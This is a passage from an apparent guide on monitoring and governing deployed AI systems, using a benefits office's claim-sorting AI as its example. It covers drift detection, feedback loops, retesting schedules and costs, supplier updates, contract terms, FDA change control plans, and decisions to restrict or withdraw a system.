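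Singh then gradually raised the ages in the dataset by up to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the largest shifts on up to 90% of days. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, had few false alarms but detected almost nothing on its default settings. These results come from one dataset and a change in one variable. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list the same number with and without it.

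*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) also found large differences between methods, in images of the ground taken from above. Detection generally improved with larger batches of images. One method worked well even with the smallest batches, while another needed much larger ones. The measured delays exclude the time needed to collect a batch, which could be most of the wait for a small benefits office.

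Watching one input at a time can miss a change in how inputs combine, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out. The shares of young claimants and self-employed claimants could both stay the same while the number of young self-employed claimants doubled. Checking every input separately also raises the chance of a false alarm, as repeated tests do. It is therefore best for the office to grade more claims when it detects input drift, and not to grade fewer just because it detects none.

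### Estimating errors before the answers are known

Some methods try to estimate the error rate before the correct answers are known. The simplest uses the AI's confidence in each answer. Suppose the AI is 98% confident about each of 8,000 claims and 83% confident about each of another 2,000. If those figures are accurate, it should make 160 errors in the first group and 340 in the second, a total of 500, or 5%. If the next month brings 6,000 claims at 98% and 4,000 at 83%, the office should expect 800 errors, or 8%.

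The estimate works only if the confidence figures stay accurate. If the law changes or a new kind of claim appears, the AI may still report 98% confidence in wrong answers, and the estimate will not change. The confidence figures may be among the first things to fail, as with the sepsis model in Kopanitsa's study.

More elaborate methods measure uncertainty or disagreement in a model's predictions. Daouk, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Robust by Design*, ran each kidney image through five versions of a model, 50 times each with small random changes to the network, and measured how uncertain the combined prediction was. This uncertainty predicted fairly well which images the model got wrong (area under the curve about 0.84). But the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the result doesn't show that the method works after drift. A deployer that has only bought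 a product also can't make these changes to the network inside it.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models to separate harmful drift from harmless drift. It reports few false alarms from harmless changes, both on standard datasets and on hospital patient records. The paper presents the method as an alert, which seems the right use. An office that gets an alert still has to grade some claims to measure the error rate.

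The same kind of chart can also work when the correct answers aren't known, if it tracks something other than errors. In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2026), Prathapan, Samala and colleagues tracked the share of mammograms that an AI classed as negative. Their chart flagged a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in that share within five days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. The benefits office could chart the share of claims sent to quick payment in the same way.

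### When a correct warning looks wrong

Waiting for real outcomes does not always solve the problem, because staff who act on a correct warning may prevent the event it predicted. Suppose the office also uses AI to flag claims that are likely to end in an overpayment. It flags 1,000 claims a month, and 400 of them would end in an overpayment if nobody intervened. Caseworkers phone the claimants and prevent 300. The records later show 100 overpayments, so only 10% of the warnings appear to have been correct, although 40% were.

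The measured figure also changes when staff performance changes. If caseworkers become busier and prevent only 200 overpayments, the AI appears to improve from 10% to 20%. A drop in staff performance could therefore hide a real decline in the AI.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in software that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. If clinicians arrange follow-up appointments for patients with high predicted risk, measurements understate the accuracy of high-risk predictions and overstate the accuracy of low-risk ones. The problem mainly affects predictions of future events. The checked samples used for sorting claims largely avoid it, because caseworkers judge each file as it was when the AI sorted it.

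The simplest remedy is to stop acting on the predictions for a while and see what happens. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, accept that this gives an unbiased measurement but point out that the organisation must then find other work for the team that normally responds. The people the team would have helped also don't get that help.

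Reweighting avoids the pause. The office looks at flagged claims that caseworkers happened not to phone about, and counts them more heavily to stand in for similar claims where they did. If caseworkers phone about 90% of one kind of claim, each of the others counts as ten. This fails if they phone about every flagged claim, because no claims without a call are left to count. Chen and colleagues note that hospitals often decide who gets extra help this way, using a fixed cut-off.

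Reweighting also fails if caseworkers skip claims for reasons missing from the records, such as a reassuring conversation with the claimant. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) rejected reweighting as its main check because the study's data supported neither assumption that reweighting requires.

Feng and colleagues compared several remedies in a simulation. They changed the patients' risks after the first 500 patients and limited the chance of a false alarm to 10% over 4,000 patients. A chart that ignored the feedback problem was sometimes the fastest to detect the change and sometimes among the slowest. The most powerful method that corrected for feedback checked whether predicted risks were too extreme, given the treatment each patient received. This method can work without reweighting or randomisation, but it assumes that the records capture the reasons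 for treatment. It is also harder to explain to a manager who approved the system on its accuracy, and an error in one small group can trigger an alarm.

Too much trust in the AI may delay the discovery of a decline, according to the simulation study *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022). If staff always follow the AI, the organisation rarely sees what would have happened otherwise.

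A randomised control group gives firmer evidence. Each month, the office could choose 50 of the 1,000 flagged claims at random and not phone those claimants. After three months it would have 150 claims, enough to estimate the 40% figure to within about eight percentage points. The office would make about 15 overpayments a month that a phone call would have prevented. That may be acceptable if it can recover the money without causing hardship, but a hospital could hardly withhold treatment from patients with suspected sepsis.

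Chen and colleagues show how to compare models using data from both groups in a small trial, the control group and the group that received help. Simply averaging the two groups' results is biased and can make the worse of two models look better. Their method reweights the helped group to resemble people who received no help, and it chose the better model more reliably than using the control group alone. The method relies on estimates of each person's risk without help and of how much help changes that risk, and these estimates can be poor when the trial is small.

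Even a randomised trial can mislead if staff behave differently during the trial than they would in normal use. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that the design of an experiment can change how strongly decision-makers, such as judges, respond to predictions. For example, caseworkers who see a warning on only some claims may take it more seriously than they would if every claim had one.

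Repeating a trial after every update would be expensive. *Just Trial Once* (2025) proposes reusing an earlier trial to estimate how an updated model would perform. The method assumes, among other things, that a more accurate model never leads to worse outcomes when staff take the same action. This assumption is plausible for a phone call about an overpayment, but the office can't confirm it from the old trial alone.

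## When to test again: schedules, events and supplier updates

The benefits office can retest its AI on fixed dates, after particular events, or both. The office can schedule and budget for quarterly tests in advance, and they take place even if nobody suspects a problem. But if the AI starts making more errors the day after a test, the office may not find out for three months. An event such as a software update can prompt a test much sooner, provided someone hears about it and realises it matters.

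### Calendar dates and event triggers

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H*, part of its AI framework, uses both. Agencies should reassess substantial-risk systems once a year. A new, full assessment should also follow immediately if any of these things happens:

- An update changes the system's core functions, how it learns or how it reaches decisions.
- The agency uses the system for a new purpose or on a new population.
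- Evidence emerges of unexpected behaviour, systematic errors or declining performance.
- Someone identifies bias, unequal effects or a constitutional problem.
- The relevant laws, policies or human rights conditions change.

The Council treats an AI feature added to a product that had none as a new deployment. This is sensible because such a feature can arrive in a routine update without anyone deciding to buy AI. If a reassessment moves a system into a higher risk class, the agency should start applying all of that class's requirements. If the new class is "prohibited", the agency should stop using the system at once.

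An agency can respond only to events it knows about. Its managers know when they extend a system to new people, and its lawyers know when the law changes, but often only the supplier knows about an update. Declining performance is noticed only if someone is already measuring it. The Council on Criminal Justice therefore advises agencies to negotiate monitoring and reassessment into their contracts, or at least to discuss with suppliers how the triggers and access to data will work. As worded, the appendix also has the supplier return to do the new assessment, so the agency should at least choose the test cases and score the answers itself.

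The appendix doesn't define how large a decline has to be to count as an event, and it calls for the same full assessment after every event. That could tempt a busy manager to decide that no event has occurred. The benefits office would do better to choose a first test that suits the event.

| Event | Who hears of it first | First test |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier announces a new version | IT staff | Stored claims with known answers, then a fresh sample |
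| A new law changes who qualifies | Lawyers | Claims the law affects, with correct answers under the new law |
| A manager wants to use the AI for housing claims | The manager | Full pre-approval testing, because this is a new use case |
| Quick payments jump from 60% to 75% of claims | The operations manager | 100 of the new quick payments |
| Complaints from seasonal workers rise | Complaints staff | A sample of seasonal workers' claims |

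### What counts as a significant modification

For high-impact uses in US federal agencies, the main event that triggers retesting is a "significant modification" under M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget defines this as a change that meaningfully alters the AI's impact and makes earlier evaluations misleading. Each agency decides what testing must follow and how soon.

Suppose the supplier replaces the claims-sorting model without notice. If the error rate rises from 5% to 7%, the office's earlier evaluation is clearly misleading and the change meets the definition. If the error rate and the kinds of error stay the same, the change probably doesn't. But the office can't tell which has happened until it tests the AI, so it can't use the definition to decide whether to test. The definition also doesn't help an office that never learns of the replacement. The office needs a simple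 routine check that would reveal a new model, and M-25-21's general duty to monitor for changes gives it a reason to run one.

A new group of users is easier to notice. Suppose the office approved the AI because experienced caseworkers caught most of its errors, and a manager now gives it to trainees. The model's error rate doesn't change, but more errors may reach claimants. The definition covers changes in "the conditions or context" of use, so the move to trainees would count if they catch noticeably fewer errors. A new group of claimants would also count if the original test included nobody like them.

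A prompt change that seems too trivial to report can still make a new test necessary. The office also uses a language model to draft letters, and a supervisor might add an instruction to keep them under 150 words. The supplier has changed nothing and the model's version is the same, but if the shorter letters leave out how to appeal, the earlier evaluation is badly misleading. Correcting a spelling mistake in the same prompt would almost certainly not require a new test.

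In all of these cases, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. The safest approach is to treat any change to the model, the prompt, the users or the claimants as significant until a short test suggests otherwise.

### How long to wait between scheduled tests

Frequent tests cost more but find faults sooner, and a simple formula balances the two. It needs four quantities:

- *C* is the cost of one test.
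- *T* is the time between tests, in years.
- *r* is the average number of new faults a year.
- *h* is the harm a fault would do if it lasted a whole year, in dollars.

The office runs 1/*T* tests a year, so testing costs *C*/*T*. A fault can start at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval before the next test finds it. Faults therefore cost about *r* × *h* × *T*/2 a year, and the total is

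yearly cost = *C*/*T* + *r* × *h* × *T*/2

As *T* grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope, −*C*/*T*² + *r* × *h*/2, equals zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*C* ÷ (*r* × *h*))

For the benefits office, a fault is a doubling of the error rate from 5% to 10%, which a retest of about 150 claims can usually detect. On 10,000 claims a month, that adds 500 errors. At $200 each, they cost $100,000 a month, so *h* is $1.2 million a year. Checking 150 claims takes two caseworkers a total of about 100 hours. At $75 an hour, *C* is $7,500. The office guesses that such a fault will occur once every five years, so *r* is 0.2. The best interval is then √(15,000 ÷ 240,000) = 0.25 years, or three months.

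| Time between tests | Testing cost per year | Harm from faults per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $90,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 months | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| 6 months | $15,000 | $60,000 | $75,000 |
| 1 year | $7,500 | $120,000 | $127,500 |

Fixed yearly intervals, such as those in Appendix H and New York City's rule on auditing hiring tools, don't vary with the number of people a system affects. Testing yearly would cost this office more than twice as much as testing quarterly. An office with 500 claims a month and otherwise identical figures should test about every 13 months, so a yearly rule is about right for it.

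The fault rate is the hardest number to estimate, because an office that has used a system for two years may never have seen a fault. Errors in the estimate have a limited effect, though, because the formula uses the square root of the rate. A rate four times as high only halves the interval. If the supplier updates the model often and the office expects one harmful fault a year, it should test about every six weeks. The office should exclude from the rate any faults that other monitoring would reveal promptly. If event triggers and the daily count of quick payments would catch half of the faults, *r* falls to 0.1 and the interval lengthens to just over four months.

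A test of 150 claims misses a doubling of the error rate about one time in five, but the formula assumes that the next test always finds the fault. With these misses included, a fault lasts three-quarters of an interval on average, instead of half, and the yearly harm under quarterly testing rises from $30,000 to $45,000. The best interval shortens to about ten and a half weeks, but switching to it would save only about $1,500 a year, so the office might as well keep its quarterly schedule.

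The calculation also depends on the $200 that the office assigns to each error, which is too low if an error can leave a family without money for food.

### What supplier updates have changed

The formula treats faults as random, but suppliers cause some of them. A supplier that hosts a model decides when to change or retire it. If the supplier retires the version the office uses, the office has to approve a replacement by the retirement date or go back to sorting claims by hand.

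Many deployers request a fixed, dated version of a model to avoid unannounced changes, but recent measurements suggest that the model's behaviour can still change under the same version name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to evaluate AI agents that adapt to feedback, and measured how strongly its evaluations and the agents' preferences were linked. In eight runs in May 2026, the measure averaged 1.18 and never fell below 0.74. In eight runs in June, with the same procedure and version name, it was exactly zero every time. The paper concludes that only an unannounced update could plausibly explain this, but exact zeros might also come from test software that could no longer read the model's answers. A deployer who got such a result would have to investigate in either case.

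*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared the answers of another fixed version in June and August. One component of the model's bias had halved, while a related component had not changed. The model also differed in how readily it reasoned before answering. The paper warns that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because the supplier can alter the software that runs a model without changing the model. The change might not have shown up at all in a single overall score.

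Model names that a supplier can redirect to newer versions are riskier still. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Small differences between tests may not mean that the model has changed, because the same version can answer a repeated question differently. In an earlier study that the paper also cites, this happened 2.8% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 7.0% with GPT-4.

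Changes in format can matter as much as changes in accuracy. *Test Before You Deploy* gave 25 programming tasks to seven versions of Anthropic's Claude, several times each. Code for databases and logins was stable across versions, but structured output varied. One version wrapped its answers in extra data, and another wrote in the wrong programming language. If the benefits office's software expects the words "quick payment" and a new version adds a polite sentence, the software might reject every claim. One function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the model changed without notice, although repeated runs varied anyway and the researchers couldn't lock the version in the web interface.

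The office needs a broad set of test claims for every update. Testing only the claims that an update will cause the system to get wrong would save work, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that reliably predicts such errors. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, one signal scored 0.80 for an update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, two versions of a Chinese language model, but only 0.59 for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 on the same programming problems.

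### Keeping control of updates

A deployer has the most influence over updates before it signs the contract. For US federal agencies, the Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) sets out what contracts should contain. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts if the agency renews or extends them after that date.

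Contracts must let the agency evaluate the AI regularly, for example every quarter or every six months. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself. This data should resemble real cases, and the supplier should not have access to it. The supplier must provide the access and time the agency needs. The agency may let the supplier run the tests, but must then monitor them closely and obtain results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

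The terms on updates are weaker. The Office of Management and Budget only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the supplier restore the old version if the new one fails. Agencies should also consider asking for notice of new AI features. An agency could follow the memorandum and still first learn of a new version from its own test results, so it is worth negotiating for more than the minimum.

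Keeping the model at a fixed version gives the office something stable to test. The contract should name the version and state how long the supplier will keep running it. It should also cover the software that runs the model, because changes to that software can alter the model's behaviour even when the version stays the same. The office should control changes to its own prompts and settings in the same way. The drawback of a fixed version is that improvements and some security fixes arrive later.

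Advance notice is useful only if it leaves enough time to test the change and decide what to do. If checking a sample takes the office three weeks and the director needs two more to decide, 30 days' notice is too short. The notice period should cover model retirements and new safety filters as well as new models.

Regression tests rerun stored cases to check whether anything that used to work no longer does. Staff have already settled the right answers, so a rerun takes very little work and the office could do one every night. This makes regression tests the most practical defence against updates that the supplier doesn't announce. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, recommends testing each update on a standing set of stored cases and on a fresh set that reflects new conditions.

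*RADE* also proposes counting how many outcomes differ between versions. Suppose the office reruns 1,000 stored claims, and the old version gets 50 wrong while the new one gets 40 wrong. The new version corrected 40 old errors but made 30 new ones, so 70 claims (7%) moved to a different queue, and staff should read those files. If most of the new errors affect self-employed people, the director might reasonably reject the new version even though it makes fewer errors overall. Before comparing versions, the office should run the old one twice to learn how many outcomes change by chance. *RADE* acknowledges that the count misses changes within an outcome, such as a letter that still goes out but now gives the wrong reason.

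An average score can also hide a failure in one important kind of task. *Test Before You Deploy* suggests grouping regression tests by risk and blocking an update if any group falls below its pass mark. In its example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of database tests, format every structured answer correctly and commit no security violations. The paper concedes that it set these thresholds by intuition and that nobody yet has a good way to show that such a test set covers enough.

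Even a version that passes should be released in stages. The office might first run it alongside the old version without using its output, and then let it sort a random 5% of claims. If its true error rate is 10%, it will make 25 more errors in a month than the old version would on those 500 claims, whereas a full release would have made 500 more. The supplier has to keep both versions running in the meantime.

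If the supplier hosts the model, the office also depends on it for rollback, which means returning to the previous version. The contract should state how long the old version will remain available after a release and how quickly the supplier must restore it. Once the old version is gone, the office's only fallback is to have its staff do the work.

### What federal buyers obtained

Federal agencies have often bought AI without such terms. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, examines 13 purchases at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and other agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. Officials at all four agencies and at the Commerce Department told GAO that it was hard to decide how to test AI before and after signing a contract.

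The disaster agency FEMA wanted generative AI to help communities plan for natural hazards. Its officials thought a new contract would take too long, so they used an existing one, which limited the AI terms they could add. As a result, they could not require the supplier to test the system after the award. Maven, a military programme that looks for potential targets in images, had also put speed first. Its early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold suppliers to account, and officials have been adding performance measures to later ones.

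Agencies sometimes got AI with other software. When the General Services Administration bought a system to track building maintenance, the supplier also offered a chatbot that the agency had not requested. GAO notes that agencies can get new capabilities faster this way but run a greater risk of unexpected costs and declining reliability if the contract has no AI terms. The General Services Administration was more careful with USAi, a platform that gives federal staff access to several language models. It runs leading models through a set of tests over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

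Contract renewal is a natural time for an organisation to review test results, provided it has kept them. FEMA staff found that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble telling types of dwelling apart. They told the supplier but did not document the problem, and FEMA extended its use of the model for 12 months. GAO found that none of the four agencies it reviewed systematically recorded what they learned from buying AI, and all four agreed to start doing so.

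The 13 purchases show how a deadline can leave an agency without the right to later tests, but speed also has value. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs said an ordinary contract can take two years, by which time the model an agency first considered may be obsolete. The purchases are not a representative sample, and all the contracts predate M-25-22, so they can't show whether the newer terms work.

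Military buyers have better guidance on testing than on what should prompt a new approval. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took two imaginary systems, an AI targeting system and a flight planner that used no machine learning, through the planning stage of the Pentagon's process for buying software. For each of five concerns, they judged whether official guidance was clear about what buyers should do.

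The guidance was explicit about testing, provided that buyers also consulted supplementary documents, but it only partly covered managing the system after release. M-25-22 helped with monitoring, updates and rollback, but nothing specified how far performance must decline before the system needs retraining or a new authorisation. Staff could therefore treat a major change to the model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs. This guidance was good enough for the flight planner, because ordinary version control covers most of what can change in it.

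Lugo and Davis recommend that planning documents define the triggers for monitoring, retraining, rollback and reauthorisation. They assessed written guidance for an invented programme, and one of them made all the ratings, so real buyers may do better or worse. Their recommendation still fits Maven, where officials had to learn from early contracts which requirements they needed.

### Approving changes in advance

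If every update needs a new approval, a supplier may delay improvements to avoid the paperwork. The FDA addresses this by letting makers of AI medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes for the FDA to review in advance.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance. It recommends that a plan contain:

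- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact

The maker submits the plan when it applies to market the device, and can do so under all three of the FDA's main routes to market. Once the agency authorises the device with its plan, the maker can make the changes the plan covers without a new submission for each. For example, a maker might plan to retrain a lung-scan model on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still finds a stated share of tumours.

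The rules have been fairly stable. Baumhardt (2025) found in *Small Change* that an earlier final version differed little from the draft, except that it extended the scope from machine learning to AI more broadly. The August 2025 text also covers labelling and quality systems, and Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that it explains when a modification still needs a new submission. Other countries may follow, since an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how agencies can adopt predetermined change control plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

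The plans arguably strengthen review because the maker has to commit to a test method before it knows the results. The FDA can object to a weak test or a low pass mark while there is still time to change it. Patients may also get a corrected model sooner, and the FDA can spend its time on changes that nobody foresaw.

The FDA approves a plan for later changes without seeing how the changed versions perform. The maker runs the tests and decides whether the results meet the plan. The plan may also rest on assumptions about patients or scanners that no longer hold when the maker uses it, and several permitted changes could together produce a device quite different from the original.

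How strict a plan is depends on how specific it is. For retraining a model that does one measurable task, a plan with firm pass marks seems at least as strict as a new application afterwards. But one update to a general-purpose language model can alter thousands of behaviours, too many for any plan to list. The FDA has not settled how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper and asked for views on evaluating these devices before marketing and monitoring them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported judging devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output would do. It warned that a framework too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools.

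A change the FDA has authorised in advance can still invalidate a hospital's own approval. If a retrained model gives slightly higher scores, the alert threshold the hospital chose for its patients may produce far more false alarms. The hospital should therefore ask whether a device has a change control plan, what the plan allows and how much notice the maker will give.

The benefits office could use the same idea in its contract. The director might let the supplier retrain the model on newer claims without a new signature, as long as each version passes the regression tests and makes no serious error on 149 urgent claims, and the supplier keeps the old version available for 90 days. Any other change would need the director's signature. The pass marks should always be set against the original 5% error rate. If the office instead allowed each version to be half a percentage point worse than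 the last, six updates could raise the error rate to 8% even though each one passed.

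## How results lead to continuing, restricting or withdrawing

When a retest result is worse than the baseline, the director of the benefits office has several options besides switching the AI off permanently. For hospitals, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests recalibrating or retraining the model, redesigning its alerts, changing where or how staff may use it, updating their training, or suspending the model while someone investigates.

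### Six possible decisions

The table lists the office's options from mildest to most severe. The last column shows one reasonable way to divide authority, since most frameworks leave that decision to the organisation.

| Decision | Evidence that would justify it | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Error rates within the limits set at approval, overall and for each group | The director |
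| Continue with conditions | An unclear result, or a small fault with a known cause | The director |
| Narrow the use | Errors concentrated in one kind of claim or one group of users | The operations manager for a month, then the director |
| Return to an earlier version | Errors that rose after an update, and an old version that does better on the same recent claims | The head of IT, with the supplier's help if it hosts the model |
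| Suspend | Credible signs of serious harm, or a large decline that nobody can explain | The operations manager, at once |
| Withdraw | A confirmed fault that repairs have not fixed, or a clearly better alternative | The director |

The director should record a decision to continue as they would any other decision. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether the director read the result and accepted it or never saw it. Conditions on continued use might include a weekly check of 100 claims and a second look at every payment over $5,000. These conditions need an end date, because temporary checks easily become permanent or stop without anyone noticing.

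Narrowing the use suits a fault that affects only some cases, as when the British hospital kept its head-scan tool for adults but stopped relying on it for children. The benefits office could also keep using the AI on every claim but let it do less. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed system for coordinating patients' care, makes this kind of change automatically. It tracks measures such as safety interventions and differences between patient groups, and a "circuit breaker" changes how much the AI may do without a person, leaving the model and the clinical guideline the same. At the benefits office, a similar system could respond to a week of poor results by stopping the AI from sending claims straight to quick payment and letting it only suggest a queue to a caseworker. This would not require a meeting, but a false alarm would give caseworkers thousands of extra files.

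Restoring an earlier version helps only if an update caused the fault. If the old and new versions both get 9% of recent claims wrong, the cause is more likely to be a change in the claims or the law. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a 2026 review of clinical governance, recommends having a rollback plan before a high-risk tool goes into use.

Suspension stops use of the AI while the benefits office investigates, and withdrawal ends permission to use it. Because the office can reverse a suspension in a day, it can suspend on much weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw. DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, suggests that hospitals pause a failing tool, then recalibrate it, and retire it if that doesn't work. Pausing is a severe step, but it comes early because nobody yet knows how bad the fault is. Pausing first would be a poor rule for a tool whose absence is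 dangerous, such as an alarm that catches patients whom busy nurses would miss. The benefits office could sensibly let the operations manager stop the AI but allow only the director to restart it.

People argue less about a bad result if they agreed beforehand what would follow from it. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) is written for institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people. It recommends that each plan for AI in real use name who reviews the results and takes corrective action, and set thresholds for modifying the system, suspending it or ending the study. The *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* gives public health agencies similar advice, but neither document supplies the thresholds.

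### When the AI stops being better than the fallback

One threshold the office can calculate is the error rate at which sorting by hand becomes cheaper. Suppose staff get 7% of claims wrong when they sort by hand, and their work costs $6 more per claim than the AI. An error costs $200 either way. Sorting by hand then costs 7% × $200 + $6, or $20 a claim. The AI's errors cost $200 times its error rate, which also reaches $20 at 10%. In general,

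break-even error rate = manual error rate + (extra cost per claim ÷ cost of an error)

| AI's error rate | Cost per claim with the AI | Cost per claim by hand | Monthly saving from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 | $20 | $100,000 |
| 7% | $14 | $20 | $60,000 |
| 10% | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| 12% | $24 | $20 | −$40,000 |

At a 7% error rate, the director has good reason to look for a fix, but switching the AI off would cost another $60,000 a month. The error rate that triggers a review should therefore be well below the one that leads to withdrawal. If an office used 6% for both, it would sometimes replace a mediocre system with a worse process.

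The answer depends on numbers the office may know only roughly. If an error costs $400, break-even falls to 8.5%. If the office estimated the manual error rate from 14 errors in 200 claims, the true rate could plausibly be from 4.2% to 11.4%, which puts break-even between 7.2% and 14.4%. The office should therefore test its staff about as carefully as it tests the AI, and repeat that test occasionally in case their skills fade.

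The same calculation can show which cases to stop giving the AI. In the earlier example, the AI's overall error rate was just over 6%, well below break-even, but it got 12.5% of self-employed people's claims wrong. These made up 3,000 of the 10,000 claims a month, and each cost $25 with the AI. If staff get their usual 7% of these claims wrong, sorting them by hand would save $15,000 a month, and the AI could keep sorting the rest.

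### A result that settles nothing

Suppose a retest finds 14 errors in 150 claims, or 9.3%. The 95% interval, the range of true error rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 5.6% to 15.1%. The AI has probably got worse, because the whole interval is above the 5% baseline and an AI with an unchanged error rate would make 14 or more errors less than 2% of the time.

The interval also includes the break-even error rate of 10%, so the test doesn't show whether the AI is still better than sorting by hand. Withdrawing it would waste $88,000 a month if its true error rate is 5.6%, while keeping it would waste $102,000 a month if the rate is 15.1%. At the best estimate, keeping it would save about $13,000 a month, but an AI exactly at break-even would make 14 errors or fewer 46% of the time.

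The director could ask for a larger test. It should use new claims, and the office should analyse the new results separately from the first. The office is retesting only because the first result was bad, and results chosen for being bad tend to overstate the problem. Checking 600 claims would cost about $30,000 in staff time. If caseworkers found 36 errors (6%), the interval would be 4.4% to 8.2%, and the office could keep the AI on cost grounds. If they found 84 (14%), the interval would be 11.5% to 17.0%, and sorting by hand would be cheaper.

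They might also find 56, which is 9.3% again. The interval would then be 7.3% to 11.9%, which still includes 10%. Reliably telling a rate of 9.3% from 10% would take about 12,000 claims, more than the office receives in a month, and cost over $600,000. That would not be worth paying to settle a difference of $13,000 a month. When the AI is this close to break-even, the cost comparison is little help, and the director should decide on other grounds, such as which people the errors affect.

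The office could continue with conditions while the larger test runs. For example, caseworkers could sort the self-employed claims by hand, which would limit the damage if the true rate is near 15% and have little downside if it isn't.

### Harms that an average cannot settle

The break-even calculation lets savings on one claim make up for harm on another. That is reasonable for small delays, which the office can put right, but not for every harm an AI system can do to people.

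Legal rights are the clearest exception. Suppose the law entitles claimants to know how to appeal, and the AI leaves this out of 1% of refusal letters. The office has broken the law in those cases even if the AI saves it $100,000 a month.

Weighing savings against harms can also justify rare, severe harms. Suppose a delayed payment occasionally leads to an eviction, and someone values the harm of each eviction at $20,000. If the AI saves $100,000 a month at a 5% error rate, four evictions a month would still leave a net benefit of $20,000. Few directors would sign an approval that stated this trade-off explicitly. A retest of 150 claims would probably not reveal the problem, because there is a 94% chance that it would include none of the four cases.

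An AI can also have a low average error rate while doing badly for one group. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claims come from people who filled in the form in a second language. The AI gets 320 of these wrong (32%) and only 180 of the other 9,000 (2%), which makes 500 errors overall (5%). Staff would get 7% wrong in both groups, so the AI is much more accurate than staff for most claimants, but its error rate for people using a second language is more than four times as high as the staff's.

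The office therefore needs separate limits for such harms, and a breach of any one should lead to a restriction, whatever the average is. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a paper on hospital governance, suggests fixing several criteria before deployment, including unacceptable differences between groups and clinically important missed cases. Deciding what is unacceptable still requires human judgement.

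Strict limits can do harm if nobody checks whether the fallback meets them too. If the AI wrongly delays 1% of urgent claims and staff delay 3%, switching it off because 1% exceeds the limit would leave more people without money for food. For severe harms, it is better to require a repair and meanwhile use whichever process does less damage. The office must stop an unlawful practice, however, even if the alternative is no better.

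### Approval that lasts and approval that lapses

How the office responds to an inconclusive result depends largely on how the director wrote the approval. A standing approval lasts until someone ends it, so anyone who wants to stop the AI has to show that it is too inaccurate. If the approval instead expires on a fixed date unless evidence renews it, those who want to keep the AI have to show that it is accurate enough.

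If the limit is the break-even error rate of 10% and the standard of proof is 95% confidence, 22 or more errors in a test of 150 claims would show that the rate is above the limit, and eight or fewer would show that it is below. Fourteen errors show neither, so the AI would stay in use under an approval that stands until withdrawn, but not under one that lapses unless renewed.

Each default leads to a different kind of mistake. If the AI's true error rate is 12%, which makes it cost $40,000 a month more than sorting by hand, this test would leave a standing approval in place 81% of the time. If the true rate is still 5%, the same test would block renewal of a lapsing approval 34% of the time. Testing 300 claims would reduce the 34% to about 5% but cost another $7,500, so an office that lets approvals lapse needs to budget for larger tests.

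The main argument for letting approvals lapse is that it gives people a reason to produce evidence. Under a standing approval, an office that never tests its AI can still keep it, which creates the same incentive not to look for problems that Owens and colleagues found in hospitals. If the approval lapses, the managers who want to keep the AI have to organise the test.

A fixed end date also helps an organisation overcome its reluctance to end a project it has already paid for. Suppose the office spent $1 million on the AI. It can't get the money back by continuing, so only future costs should matter. But the manager who argued for the purchase may find it easier to order a third repair than to admit that the purchase failed. When the renewal date arrives, someone has to make the case for the AI again, ideally to people who weren't involved the first time.

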